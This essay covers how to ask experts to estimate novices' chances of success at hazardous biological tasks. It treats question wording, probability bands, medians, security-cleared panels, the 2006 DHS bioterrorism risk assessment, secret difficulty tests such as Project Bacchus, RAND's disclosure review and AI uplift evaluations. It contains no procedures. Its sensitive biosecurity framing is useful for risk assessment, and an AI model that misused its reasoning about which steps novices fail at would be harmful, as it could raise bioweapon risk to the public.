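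The experts' individual answers varied even more than the comparison suggests. Righetti reports that they spanned several orders of magnitude, even with the most extreme ones excluded. In interviews, some experts thought that a trained biologist would struggle with a virus outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed using online resources and courses. Vague wording may explain some of this disagreement but can't explain all of it, since the survey specified the task, the people and the time.

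### Details that are worth keeping exact

For science graduates, the survey's median success rate rose from 0.8% after three months of effort to 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. If a question about "a novice" doesn't give a time limit, experts have to assume one, and their answers could vary almost ninefold depending on the time limit they assume.

If experts are equally likely to assume three, six or twelve months, and otherwise agree with those medians, their answers will have a standard deviation of about 0.9 in log-odds. That is three times the invented figure of 0.3 that the error budget used for coarse-graining loss. Using 0.9 instead, with the other figures unchanged, raises the typical error in the odds from a factor of 3.7 to a factor of 4.9. Averaging over a panel would remove some of this error, but not if most of the experts assumed the same wrong period.

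Stating the time limit costs almost nothing in safety. A malicious reader would learn that a year of practice works better than three months, which is true of nearly every skill. For risk assessors the figures are valuable. The overall rate of 1% comes from weighting each success rate by the share of people who would persist for that long. Using Righetti's rounded estimates, of those who work at the task for at least a month, 16% stop between three and six months, 8% stop between six and twelve, and 8% continue for a year or more:

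16% × 0.8% + 8% × 3.5% + 8% × 7% ≈ 1%

In Righetti's full calculation, people who persist for at least a year account for 63% of the expected successes, and those who persist for at least six months account for 85%. Righetti concludes that AI would have to speed novices up considerably within their first three to six months to increase the total by much, because most people give up by then. An overall success rate alone would not be enough to draw this conclusion.

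The definition of a novice matters as much as the time limit. Righetti's best estimate is 1% for science graduates and 0.05% for people with neither a science degree nor a doctorate in laboratory biology, a twentyfold difference.

Exact success criteria also let people check forecasts later. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. Most expected this after 2030. By April 2025, the institute and SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do it. If the organisers had asked only when AI would become "useful to virologists", the participants could have argued that they were right. The organisers could specify the test and the score to match without including any of the test's contents.

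The table suggests how specific each part of a question about a hazardous task should be.

| Part of the question | How specific | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Education and experience | Exact | Changes the estimate up to twentyfold and reveals nothing about the task |
| Months of effort | Exact | Changes the estimate almost ninefold |
| Result that counts as success | Exact, without the method of testing it | Makes the answer checkable in principle |
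| Equipment and materials | Whether the novice has them, but no list | Separates laboratory skill from the work of obtaining supplies |
| Name of the agent | A class, with the intended difficulty stated | A name may attract attention to one agent |
| Steps and causes of failure | Left out | High hazard and doubtful benefit |

A precise definition of success can reveal what the task is. When it does, the organisers have to make the definition less specific or show the question to fewer people. They should make the time limit less specific only as a last resort, because it has a large effect on the estimate and almost no effect on safety.

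### What rounding costs

Bands have long been popular outside biosecurity, especially in intelligence work, and they can fail badly. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30% but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were good.

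Friedman and colleagues then measured how much such vagueness reduces accuracy. They took 888,328 numerical probability forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 questions in world politics between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a band and recalculated the Brier score, for which lower is better. The table shows the median increase in the score across the questions for bands of equal width.

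| Forecasters | Seven bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| All forecasters | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Trained, working in groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The best forecasters lost the most because their exact numbers contained the most information. The percentages somewhat exaggerate the difference, since superforecasters started with a median score of 0.032, compared with 0.121 for all forecasters. A 10% rise from 0.032 is about 0.003, roughly twice the absolute loss for all forecasters.

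The loss of accuracy depends heavily on where the bands begin and end. The official US intelligence scale also has seven bands, but the lowest and highest cover only about 5 percentage points each. Rounding superforecasters' answers to that scale raised their median error score by 1.7%, compared with 10.2% for seven equal bands. Organisers can therefore avoid much of the loss by moving the boundaries, without adding more bands.

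#### Small probabilities

The most relevant result for difficulty elicitations concerns forecasts from 0% to 14%, the lowest of the seven equal bands. Rounding moved all of these to about 7%. This made the median Brier score 32% worse among superforecasters. Among forecasters as a whole, it improved the median Brier score by 0.5% and the logarithmic score by 7.5%.

Rounding can help because many people are too confident when they call something nearly impossible. If events that a forecaster gives a 1% chance happen 5% of the time, replacing 1% with 7% improves the forecast. Almost a fifth of the forecasts in the data were exactly 0% or 100%, and the logarithmic score penalizes such forecasts very heavily when they are wrong.

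This benefit may not carry over to novices. In the laboratory trial, the typical expert's forecast was too high, so rounding low answers upwards would usually have made them worse. An exception is the median of 12% that Parry and colleagues found across all forecasters, which rounding would have lowered to 7%, almost exactly the observed rate. That would have been luck, because the middle of the band does not depend on the difficulty of the task.

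Friedman and colleagues also rounded the numbers after the forecasters had given them, rather than randomly assigning people to answer in numbers or in bands. Experts who know they only need to choose a band may think less carefully, so the real loss could be larger than the table shows. The forecasts were about political events an average of 76 days ahead, not success rates in a laboratory.

Experts may round their answers even when they can write any number. In the political data, 49% of the forecasts were multiples of 10% and another 25% were other multiples of 5%. Clements (2021), in *Rounding Behaviour of Professional Macro-Forecasters*, found that over half of professional forecasters' probabilities of an economic decline in the current quarter were multiples of 10%. Less accurate forecasts were more likely to be rounded, although Clements cautions that poor forecasters may round more.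 An expert who thinks in multiples of 5% can't give an estimate between zero and 5%, where most estimates for novices at hazardous tasks belong.

In the study by Friedman and colleagues, the average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 equal probability bands. Training may help people use more bands. Across all forecasters, education and numeracy hardly predicted how many bands a person could use, but those who had received about an hour of training in probability could use more than others. An hour of training would add little time to most expert exercises.

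### Why a band of 0–5% is too wide

A band of 0–5% includes success rates of both 0.1% and 5%, but among a million novices the first would mean 1,000 successes and the second 50,000. The Brier score also changes little between the two, rising by only 0.0024 on average if an expert says 5% when the true rate is 0.1%.

*Precision of Sets of Forecasts* argues for measuring precision in bits instead of percentage points. A bit corresponds to a doubling, so the distance from 0.1% to 5% is between five and six bits, while the distance from 50% to 55% is a small fraction of one. A band of 5 percentage points is therefore much wider in bits near zero than near 50%.

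Righetti's model shows how this can affect a risk assessment. It estimates yearly deaths by multiplying six quantities: the number of people with the necessary means, the share who could succeed in the laboratory, the share of those who could overcome practical obstacles, the share who would try, the chance that an attack would start an epidemic, and the deaths that an epidemic would cause. An error in any factor changes the estimate by the same proportion, at least for the group of people to which that factor applies.

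The model includes about 150,000 people with a doctorate in laboratory biology and about 20 million with a science degree. At Righetti's 20% success rate, about 30,000 of the specialists could succeed. The science graduates would add 20,000 people if 0.1% of them could succeed, or a million if 5% could. The band from 0.1% to 5% is therefore too wide to show whether novices are a minority of the people who could succeed or nearly all of them, which is the main reason for asking about novices.

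Less specific answers also make uplift harder to see. Righetti examines a threshold at which an AI system raises the success rate of science graduates by 10 percentage points, from about 1% to 11%. In the model, this increase and AI help with planning together raise the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by an individual or a very small group from 0.15% to 1.0%. Eleven reviewers gave similar median estimates, from 0.1% to 0.6%. But if AI raised the success rate from 0.2% to 4%, a twentyfold increase, experts would tick the same band before and after.

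#### A better scale with the same number of bands

Organisers who want to keep bands can make each one cover a similar ratio instead of a similar number of percentage points. For example, they could use seven bands of below 0.1%, 0.1–0.3%, 0.3–1%, 1–3%, 3–10%, 10–30% and above 30%. To turn a band into a number, they would take the square root of the product of its limits, which gives about 1.7% for the 1–3% band. The true answer would then differ from that number by a factor of less than two, except in the first and last bands.

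Rounding to threefold bands gives an error with a standard deviation of about 0.3 in log-odds, the same as the invented figure in the error budget. If a 0–5% band covers anything from 0.1% to 5%, the standard deviation is about 1.1, and the typical factor by which the odds are off rises from 3.7 to 5.5. Threefold bands are as easy to fill in as the coarser ones.

Experts' answers also combine better on such a scale. If six of ten experts choose 1–3% and four choose 3–10%, averaging the logarithms of their answers gives 2.7%, which is more precise than any individual answer. If the lowest band were 0–5%, most of them would choose it, and averaging would not recover the lost detail.

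Replacing exact answers with bands does little for safety, which depends on what the organisers ask about. When the question is about a whole procedure, a malicious reader learns scarcely more from an exact answer such as 1% than from a band of 0–5%. When the questions are about separate steps, bands do not remove the hazard. In the croissant example, seven steps had a success rate of 90% and one had a rate of 15%, so even a scale with only two answers, "below half" and "above half", would expose the hard step.

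### Publishing only the median

Organisers can ask precise questions, collect precise answers and then publish only a summary. The Forecasting Research Institute reported its survey mainly as group medians. Medians are useful because a few strange answers do not affect them. Righetti found that some answers to a related question, about how many people would try to cause an epidemic, implied absurdly high numbers.

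Reporting only the median of experts' estimates hides how much they disagree. Suppose five experts put a success rate at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 30%. Their median is 1%, the same as if all five had said 1%, but their mean is about 8%. A risk assessor who gives all five opinions equal weight should expect about eight times as many successful novices as the median implies.

The 95% confidence intervals in the institute's published chart could mislead a hasty reader, because they show uncertainty about the median, not the spread of opinion. If 46 experts' answers had a standard deviation of 2 on a natural logarithmic scale, a typical answer would differ from the median by a factor of about seven. The standard error of the median would be only about 0.37, or a factor of 1.4. With enough experts, the interval can become very narrow even if they disagree widely and are all wrong.

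Medians are also hard to combine. To calculate an overall success rate, Righetti multiplied the median answers about persistence by those about success. Here is an invented example of how that can go wrong:

| Expert | Share who persist | Success if they persist | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| B | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 0.5% |

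Multiplying the two medians gives 4%, which is eight times the median of the experts' own overall estimates. Organisers who have the individual answers can avoid this discrepancy by calculating each expert's overall estimate and publishing the median of those.

The same difficulty affects before-and-after comparisons. In the institute's survey, the experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a particular virus, and 0.4% if AI safeguards and mandatory screening of genetic material orders were also in place. Perhaps most experts thought these measures would remove about two-thirds of the risk, or perhaps some thought they would remove nearly all of it and others thought they would do nothing. Publishing the median of the experts' individual reductions would show which is closer to the truth.

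Separate results for each kind of expert would be useful too. Of the 46 experts, 27 had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only and 8 in laboratory biology only. In the forecasts of the novice trial, virologists were further from the result than biosecurity experts, so a single median for all experts may depend heavily on how many of each the organisers recruited. The median for the group of eight would be imprecise, and readers might be able to guess who gave which answer. Organisers could give ranges instead of individual answers for groups of that size.

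For a question about a whole procedure, organisers could safely publish the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles, the mean and the medians for each type of expert, because none of these figures describes how to do the task. Readers could then see how much the experts disagreed, for example by a factor of a hundred, and include that uncertainty in their own calculations. To learn why the experts disagreed, someone would have to compare their reasons, and for a hazardous task those reasons are the most sensitive material in the exercise.

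## What do security-cleared panels add, and what do they cost?

With a restricted panel, organisers can limit who sees a question instead of making the question vaguer. They can tell members exactly which procedure they mean, and members can compare reasoning that is too sensitive to share more widely. However, the organisers have few people to choose from, and hardly anyone outside the panel can check the answers.

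### How a restricted panel works

Organisers start by vetting panel members. A private institute may check a person's employer, references and publications. A government can require a security clearance, which follows a background investigation and carries penalties for disclosure. Under the *need-to-know* rule, even people with a clearance see only what their part of the work requires.

The organisers can also split the work into tiers. Suppose the cookery school wants to protect a secret cheese. Three senior bakers know which cheese it is and write the questions. Other bakers each answer questions about one stage, without learning the name of the cheese or what the other stages are. If one of them talks, an outsider learns about only that stage. An analyst combines the numbers, and the school publishes one success rate with a range.

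Tiers make some questions harder to answer. Experts should estimate how often beginners who complete one stage also complete the next, but a baker who has seen only the second stage cannot judge what sort of beginner completes the first. The senior bakers would have to estimate the connection between the stages themselves, and the planners of the novice laboratory trial got a similar connection wrong even though they could see every task.

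Deference is another risk in a small field where the members know one another. A junior analyst may hesitate to contradict someone who spent twenty years in a weapons-inspection programme. Organisers can reduce this by collecting answers privately before discussion, but that won't make members think differently if they all had the same training.

### A better question from a smaller pool

Cleared experts may know about failed plots, old state programmes and secret tests that never reached the open literature. They can also answer a question about the target task itself, so the organisers need neither a proxy nor a coarse description. Against this, a small panel of similar people averages out less error than a large and varied one. If each expert's error has a standard deviation of σ and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n experts has an error of:

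Standard deviation of the average = σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

Suppose each expert's error has a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. If the errors of 30 varied experts have a correlation of 0.2, their averaged estimate has a typical error of 0.48, a factor of 1.6 in the odds. For six similar experts with a correlation of 0.6, the typical error is 0.82, a factor of 2.3. Recruiting more people of the same kind barely helps, because the error cannot fall below 0.77 however many take part. These correlations are invented, but people who trained together and read the same classified reports probably do make similar mistakes.

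The error budget allows a rough comparison of open and restricted panels, using invented figures. An open panel that answers a coarse question about a harmless proxy is typically off by a factor of 3.7 in the odds, or about 1.3 in log-odds. The assumed error for experts asked directly about the target task is 1.1 in log-odds. A restricted panel would therefore do better only if the error from its unusual membership stayed below √(1.73 − 1.21), or about 0.7.

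That allowance is modest. In the forecasts of the novice trial, the virologists' median forecast for the internet-only group was about 1.1 higher in log-odds than the median of all forecasters, and further from the actual result. Clearing only virologists would have lost organisers more accuracy than they gained from a better question. One trial is weak evidence for this, and organisers need not fill a panel with a single profession.

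Critics say that bodies with restricted access have drawn on too narrow a range of expertise. According to the Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science*, US intelligence analysts who assess biological threats have only limited, ad hoc contact with science advisers, and many assessments dwell on technical details at the expense of social factors. According to an article published by PRI (2016), the US government's biosecurity advisory board, which controlled access to critical information during a dispute over bird flu research, consulted the intelligence agencies only after issuing its first recommendations. The article argues that such boards also need social scientists who study what terrorists want and can do.

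### The Homeland Security assessment

The best-documented example of secret expert estimates in this field is the US Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment. A 2004 presidential directive had called for regular assessments of the biological threat. *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019) reports that DHS contracted the work to Battelle Memorial Institute, which finished in nine months, and that DHS sent the classified result to the White House in January 2006.

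The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk. Its model divided an attack into 17 stages, from the decision to attack to the official response. Experts estimated the probability of each possible outcome at each stage, and a computer multiplied these probabilities along every path and combined the results with estimates of deaths. The assessment covered far more than laboratory difficulty, but it faced the same problem of turning private judgments about rare events into numbers that others could use.

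DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the method. In its 2008 final report, the review committee advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected its faults. According to the National Academies summary, these faults ranged from mathematical mistakes to models far more detailed than the data could support.

#### Too many questions

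Secrecy allowed the organisers to ask many detailed questions. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* reports that the model had, in theory, up to 350 million paths for each agent, built from at least 5,448 distinct probabilities. An expert who spent one minute on each probability would need about 91 hours for a single agent. The committee recommended merging stages wherever possible. As the 14-step example showed, splitting a procedure into many small steps is also hard to justify on accuracy alone, so being able to ask very specific questions may have done little to improve the assessment.

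For each outcome, the experts also had to give an expected probability and, reportedly, some guidance on its range. Analysts then converted these into a full distribution by a method that the documents did not specify. The resulting distributions can be inconsistent with each other. If a stage has two possible outcomes and the first has probability A, the second must have probability 1 − A, so an expert's uncertainty about one must mirror the uncertainty about the other. The National Academies point out in an appendix that experts could easily give two distributions that break this rule, and someone would then have to explain to them that their answers were meaningless.

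The committee argued that the distributions were unnecessary anyway, because only their averages affect the final distribution of consequences. If an expert thinks the chance of success at a stage is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, success is as likely as if the expert had said 30%.

That is correct for one stage, but with several stages it depends on what the experts are unsure about. Suppose two stages each have a chance of either 10% or 50%, and the same unknown fact decides both. The chance of completing both stages is the average of 1% and 25%, or 13%, but multiplying the two average chances gives only 9%. Asking for conditional rates avoids this error too. Ranges also show how unsure each expert is, so they are worth collecting for a few important questions, but not for thousands.

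#### An error that few people could catch

One part of the model estimated how many attacks would follow a successful first one. If each further attack succeeds with probability λ and the series ends at the first failure, the expected total is 1 + λ + λ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − λ). The assessment used a different formula. The committee pointed out the mistake when it visited the contractor in October 2006, but later briefing materials contained a new formula that was also wrong.

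| Formula for the expected number of attacks | Result if λ = 0.5 | Result if λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 1 + λ/(1 + λ)² | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Revised: 1 + λ/(1 − λ)² | 3 | 91 |
| Correct: 1/(1 − λ) | 2 | 10 |

The model multiplied the consequences by this number. At λ = 0.9, which the committee chose only as an illustration, the first formula made them about eight times too small and the second about nine times too large. Any student of probability could have found the error, but very few had permission to look at the model. Open models contain such errors too, and nobody knows how long this one would have lasted in a published paper.

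#### Hiding the total from people with clearances

DHS reported each agent's risk as a share of the total for all agents, but did not report the total or the expected number of deaths from each agent. In the committee's example, if better detection and response cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third, none of the numbers in the assessment would change. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly objected that the assessment did not show how worried the country should be about bioterrorism compared with other threats.

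The omission also prevented anyone from reproducing the results or checking them independently. It added no obvious protection, because the normalised results were classified and the full ones would have been too. The committee guessed that the omission was a well-meant attempt to make the numbers seem less stark.

In a public document, it would have been safer to give the total and leave out the ranking, as with the table of croissant steps. DHS gave its cleared readers the ranking, which is the more hazardous information, without the total they needed to decide how much to spend.

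#### What DHS replied

DHS (2008) rejected most of this in a technical response to a draft of the report. It said that White House staff had asked for relative risks, that the totals could be restored at the push of a button, and that a committee member had helped DHS staff improve the relative measure. It accepted that one of the alleged mathematical errors was real but said it had not affected the results. It also accused the committee of reviewing the wrong disease model, which was proposed for the 2008 edition and had been used for only six of the 28 agents in the 2006 assessment.

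DHS added that a simpler parallel analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking. This is more reassuring about the computer model than about the judgments, since two analyses that draw on the same experts will share the experts' mistakes.

The committee and DHS disagreed most sharply about how to model terrorists' choices. The committee objected to asking experts how likely a terrorist was to choose a given option, because terrorists adapt to defences. It wanted models that calculate the attacker's best choice. DHS replied that its intelligence analysts had already taken terrorists' aims into account, and that modelling the best choice means assuming attackers have knowledge they lack. Both points seem reasonable. The dispute matters less for estimates of novices' success, because a laboratory procedure does not change in response to a country's defences, although people may switch to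 an easier one.

An outsider can't settle most of these disputes. For example, the committee says it received the full assessment only after its milder interim report, while DHS cites security records showing that it had sent copies to the chair and another member before that report was formally published. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) notes that the assessment was originally classified SECRET. Officials declassified only portions of it for the committee's published report.

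Feedback was also slow. The committee began work in August 2006 and published its report in September 2008, more than two and a half years after the assessment had gone to the White House. DHS had produced its next edition by the time Parnell and colleagues, all committee members, published their commentary. They judged that none of the changes in that edition would have altered their findings. DHS said publicly that it would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in future editions.

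#### Who the experts were

Parnell and colleagues write that dozens of biological weapons experts supplied the probabilities. According to the committee's report, most of the experts came from Battelle itself, although DHS planned to draw on a much wider group later. Each probability was a group's consensus, so a reader could not tell whether the members had agreed from the start or deferred to someone senior. The experts do not seem to have answered any seed questions.

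Using one employer's staff also creates a potential conflict of interest. In December 2006 Battelle won the contract to run the government's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, later reported that the laboratory bases its research on threats mainly on the results of the risk assessment and the gaps in knowledge it identifies. A contractor's experts could therefore influence how much work their employer later received. There is no evidence that anyone skewed an estimate for this reason, but an open exercise would have let outsiders look for signs of it.

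Even people with access did not always use the results. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* found that DHS had used its assessments directly in two of 12 response plans and as background in another seven. Planners for the first two thought the assessments were more accurate than earlier assumptions. The public report is an edited version of one that GAO issued in classified form in October 2011.

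### What open surveys could and could not ask

In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar published 85 experts' answers to 21 questions about nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Lugar and his staff had chosen 132 people to invite and warned that the survey was not a scientific poll. Booker, Baxter and Scouras reanalysed the results in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024).

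One question asked for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" within ten years. The median answer was 20% and the average 32.6%, but answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The question didn't define "major" or "numerous", so some of that spread may come from different readings. It also combined the difficulty of making a weapon with the chance that somebody would want to, and readers can't separate the two from an expert's single number. A cleared panel could have asked about each part in detail.

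Booker and colleagues also found that about 12% of answers to the eight questions about attacks fell between 50% and 59%, compared with roughly 4% in each neighbouring band. They suspect that many experts answered exactly 50%, which people often say to mean that they do not know. The type of weapon and the length of the period explained only 8% of the variation in answers. The other 92% remains unexplained because nobody recorded the experts' reasoning.

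None of the attacks in the survey had happened by 2024, and Booker and colleagues conclude that the experts predicted poorly. The experts probably were too pessimistic, but ten years produced only four outcomes with which to score them. Their average ten-year forecasts were 29.2% for a nuclear attack, 32.6% for a biological one, 30.5% for a chemical one and 39.8% for a radiological one. If all four averages had been exactly right and the attacks were independent, there would still have been about a 20% chance that none occurred. A secret panel that forecasts attacks has to wait just as long to be scored. Success rates on harmless tasks give much faster feedback, so there is good reason to score a panel's members on those first.

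Ten years later, *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) reported a Delphi study of 59 experts. In this method, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. They usually don't know who said what, so they have less reason to defer to a famous name. The study started from the premise that judging the security risks of biological research requires first estimating how likely biological weapons are to threaten the country and how easily someone could misuse legitimate research.

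Broad questions like these are safe to put to an open panel because the answers don't describe how to do anything. Questions about policy are safe too. Another Delphi study, *Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government*, asked US specialists which principles and safeguards should govern laboratory research into biological threats. An open panel cannot safely discuss why a beginner would fail at a particular hazardous procedure, and that is often why two experts' estimates differ.

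The Lugar survey was a much cruder elicitation than the DHS assessment, but Lugar published the wording of each question, charts of the answers and the participants' names. Publishing these details did not stop most documents that cited the survey from ignoring Lugar's warning and taking the numbers at face value, but it did allow three people with no special access to find the survey's faults 19 years later.

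### Does classified information improve forecasts?

Governments restrict panels to people with security clearances partly because they believe secret information improves estimates. The public evidence on this comes from forecasts of world politics and is inconclusive.

US intelligence agencies have run a prediction market on a classified network. Analysts trade points on the outcomes of events, and the price serves as a forecast. Researchers compared the market with 41 intelligence reports written between 2012 and 2014. The reports used phrases such as "cannot rule out" instead of numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and judged what probabilities they implied for 99 questions. On average, the market's probabilities were 11.4 percentage points closer to the outcomes than those the five readers inferred from the reports.

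A critic who reanalysed the data doubted that this was a fair test of the reports. The readers had made their own forecasts before reading, and these correlated strongly (0.52) with the probabilities they later attributed to the reports. Their own forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.194, which was better than the 0.252 for the attributed probabilities and not significantly different from the market's score. The reports may therefore have seemed weak because vague prose is hard to turn into numbers. The readers also differed greatly in skill, with average scores from 0.145 to 0.362, so five other people might have produced a different result.

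The market traders, the readers and the report writers all had clearances, so neither side of this dispute measured the value of classified information. A comparison between cleared and uncleared people comes closer. The best forecasters in an open tournament are often said to have beaten intelligence analysts with classified information by about 30%, but much of that gap may be due to a sophisticated statistical method used to combine the tournament forecasts and not the analysts'. The result suggests that skill and good averaging can make up for a lack of classified information on political questions, which newspapers cover every day. Classified files could be worth more for hazardous laboratory work, because newspapers do not cover failed attempts at it.

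An agency could run a randomised test of whether background material makes a cleared panel's estimates more accurate. It would choose questions whose answers it already knew from its own files, randomly give half the panel the relevant background material and the other half only public sources, and compare the two groups' errors in log-odds. It could then publish the difference without revealing any of the questions. No agency seems to have published such a test.

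### Secret tests of difficulty

Governments have occasionally tested difficulty directly instead of asking experts about it. In the Nth Country Experiment, which ran from 1964 to 1967, a US weapons laboratory hired a few young physicists with doctorates but no experience of nuclear weapons. It asked them to design one from public sources alone, to see whether a country without secret information could do the same. The laboratory's specialists judged the design credible. The government later released a heavily redacted report.

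The experiment is better evidence of how hard the design is than of how hard the whole task is. The physicists did not have to obtain materials or build anything, and when they described a test they wanted to run, specialists calculated its result for them. They were also far from novices. Because there was only one team, its success is compatible with a wide range of underlying success rates for such teams, even one as low as a third.

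The nearest biological equivalent is Project Bacchus, which a US defence agency ran around 1999 and 2000. A small team set up a production site using ordinary commercial purchases, to learn whether a group could do so without attracting attention. The team worked with harmless bacteria, so this was in effect a secret benign proxy task. It succeeded, and newspapers made the project public in September 2001. Like the physicists, the team members were not beginners, and they had government money and legal protection.

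Unlike the open laboratory trial, Bacchus could include the practical obstacles outside the laboratory as well as the work inside it, but its secrecy drew criticism. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing or producing biological agents in types or quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. The US government considered the project defensive and lawful, and its use of harmless bacteria supports that view. Critics replied that a hidden production site looks the same from outside whatever its purpose, and that the United States would have been alarmed to find one in another country. They also objected that the government had left the work out of the annual declarations that convention members make to reassure one another. A separate secret project, which involved a model of a weapon, drew stronger legal objections because the convention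 also bans equipment designed to deliver biological agents for hostile use.

These objections apply to difficulty tests in general. A government that secretly measures how easily people could make a weapon may persuade its rivals that it wants one, and they may respond with secret work of their own. The concern continued after Bacchus. *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* reports that the US government originally intended to classify all work at the Fort Detrick centre that carries out threat research. Declaring that such work exists and what it is for, while keeping its results secret, would answer part of the objection with little loss of safety.

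Secret tests can supply seed questions for a cleared panel, because an agency that knows how a test turned out can ask new members to predict the result before revealing it. But two or three tests are far fewer than the 15 seed questions that Hanea and Nane recommend, and the participants in those tests were more skilled than the novices the panel would later assess.

### Cleared evaluators and AI models

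Governments now face the same choice when they test whether AI models could help someone make a weapon. A tester who knows what is hard about a hazardous procedure can judge whether a model's answer would help, but often cannot explain that judgment to the company that built the model.

One arrangement made public in 2025 used tiers to avoid this problem. Specialists at the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, gave the AI company Anthropic a list of warning signs that its staff were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build an automatic filter for worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. The agency kept its secrets, and Anthropic could measure the filter's accuracy on conversations the company had written for the test.

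Public documents contain much less about cleared testing in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Readers cannot learn from this how large a rise in novices' success the companies had in mind or who judged it.

Secrecy in this area comes from companies as well as governments. Anterola and colleagues note that AI companies often rely on internal tests, which makes it hard for anyone else to verify whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. They propose that companies share a minimum threshold and a common way of measuring it, so that outsiders can compare and audit the results. Cleared evaluators could similarly publish their scoring method, their definition of a novice and their record on harmless seed questions, and keep only the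 hazardous questions secret.

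## Who decides what may be asked and published, and what does withholding cost?

To keep only the hazardous questions secret, someone has to decide which ones are hazardous. In the United States, that is usually the organisation running the exercise. Lewis and colleagues note that the US government concluded in 1985 that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, with security classification as the main exception. Official reviews of risky biology concentrate on laboratory work with listed agents, and a survey of expert opinion involves no laboratory work, so organisers need their own procedure.

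### RAND's disclosure framework

Atanda and colleagues wrote a procedure for reviewing projects at the research organisation RAND and offered it to other institutions as a starting point. It requires three reviews of each project.

The first review happens while the team is writing its proposal. The lead researcher fills in a form, usually in under half an hour. The researcher first states whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known type or make an existing one worse. If not, the form ends there. Otherwise, the researcher describes the information, who could misuse it, how serious the harm might be, how to reduce the risk and what good the information could do. The organisation's leaders then decide whether the project may go ahead.

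The second review comes within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the project's midpoint. It has 16 questions and takes about an hour. The team scores the likelihood of harm from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain) and its consequences from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Some questions are about how well anyone could prevent, detect or trace misuse. The team averages the scores on each scale and uses the two averages to place the project in one of four risk groups on a five-by-five grid.

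| Risk group | Do the research? | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | No restrictions |
| Intermediate | Yes | Results without hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Yes | Nothing publicly; only selected people who need the results see them |
| Critical | No | Nothing |

The third review repeats both forms at the end of the project, before publication, to catch unexpected hazards. In difficult cases, the leaders can consult a board of internal and outside experts, but they make the final decision themselves and may depart from the grid.

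Suppose the cookery school wants to ask 12 cheesemakers how many beginners could copy its secret cheese. It fears that a rival will sell a copy. In the first review, the school answers "maybe", because the cheesemakers' reasons could show where copies go wrong. In the second, it scores the four likelihood questions 4, 3, 3 and 2 (average 3) and the four consequence questions 3, 2, 2 and 1 (average 2). Atanda and colleagues place a project with these averages in the intermediate group, so the school publishes the overall success rate and its range but leaves out the written reasons and the rates for separate stages. In the final review, it removes a comment about the time limit that looks harmless but also mentions the crucial stage.

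The second review could easily come too late for an elicitation. If the school's survey lasts six weeks, the midpoint review falls in week three, and by then the cheesemakers may already have read the questions. Organisers should therefore complete both forms before sending out the questionnaire.

The likelihood scale also works badly for rare events. RAND made it by merging bands of the US intelligence scale, so the lowest score covers every probability up to about 20%. Atanda and colleagues warn that the grid can give a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance the same score, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. The 0–5% band for novices has the same problem. Atanda and colleagues recommend calculating the expected harm directly when an outcome is unlikely but very serious.

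Sharing results with only a few people has limits too. One expert RAND consulted said that information is very difficult to control once the government has it, even under a need-to-know rule.

### The novice trial's advisory board

Hong and colleagues report that a board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design of their novice laboratory trial, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. They thank ten board members by name. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, both helped fund the trial and each had one representative on the board.

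Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. But a board that authorises publication can still affect what the public learns about AI and biological weapons, and AI companies have an interest in that. There is no sign that any funder's representative misused a seat on the board, and two members out of ten could rarely decide a vote. Organisers of similar studies could remove the doubt by having funders' representatives abstain from votes on publication.

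The board's decision was probably easier because the design had removed much of the hazard. The tasks used harmless materials, and no task's product was an ingredient for the next, so together they did not form a recipe. The team could then publish its advance registration, analysis plan and code. METR (2026) argues that policymakers can interpret such trials correctly only if the methods are transparent.

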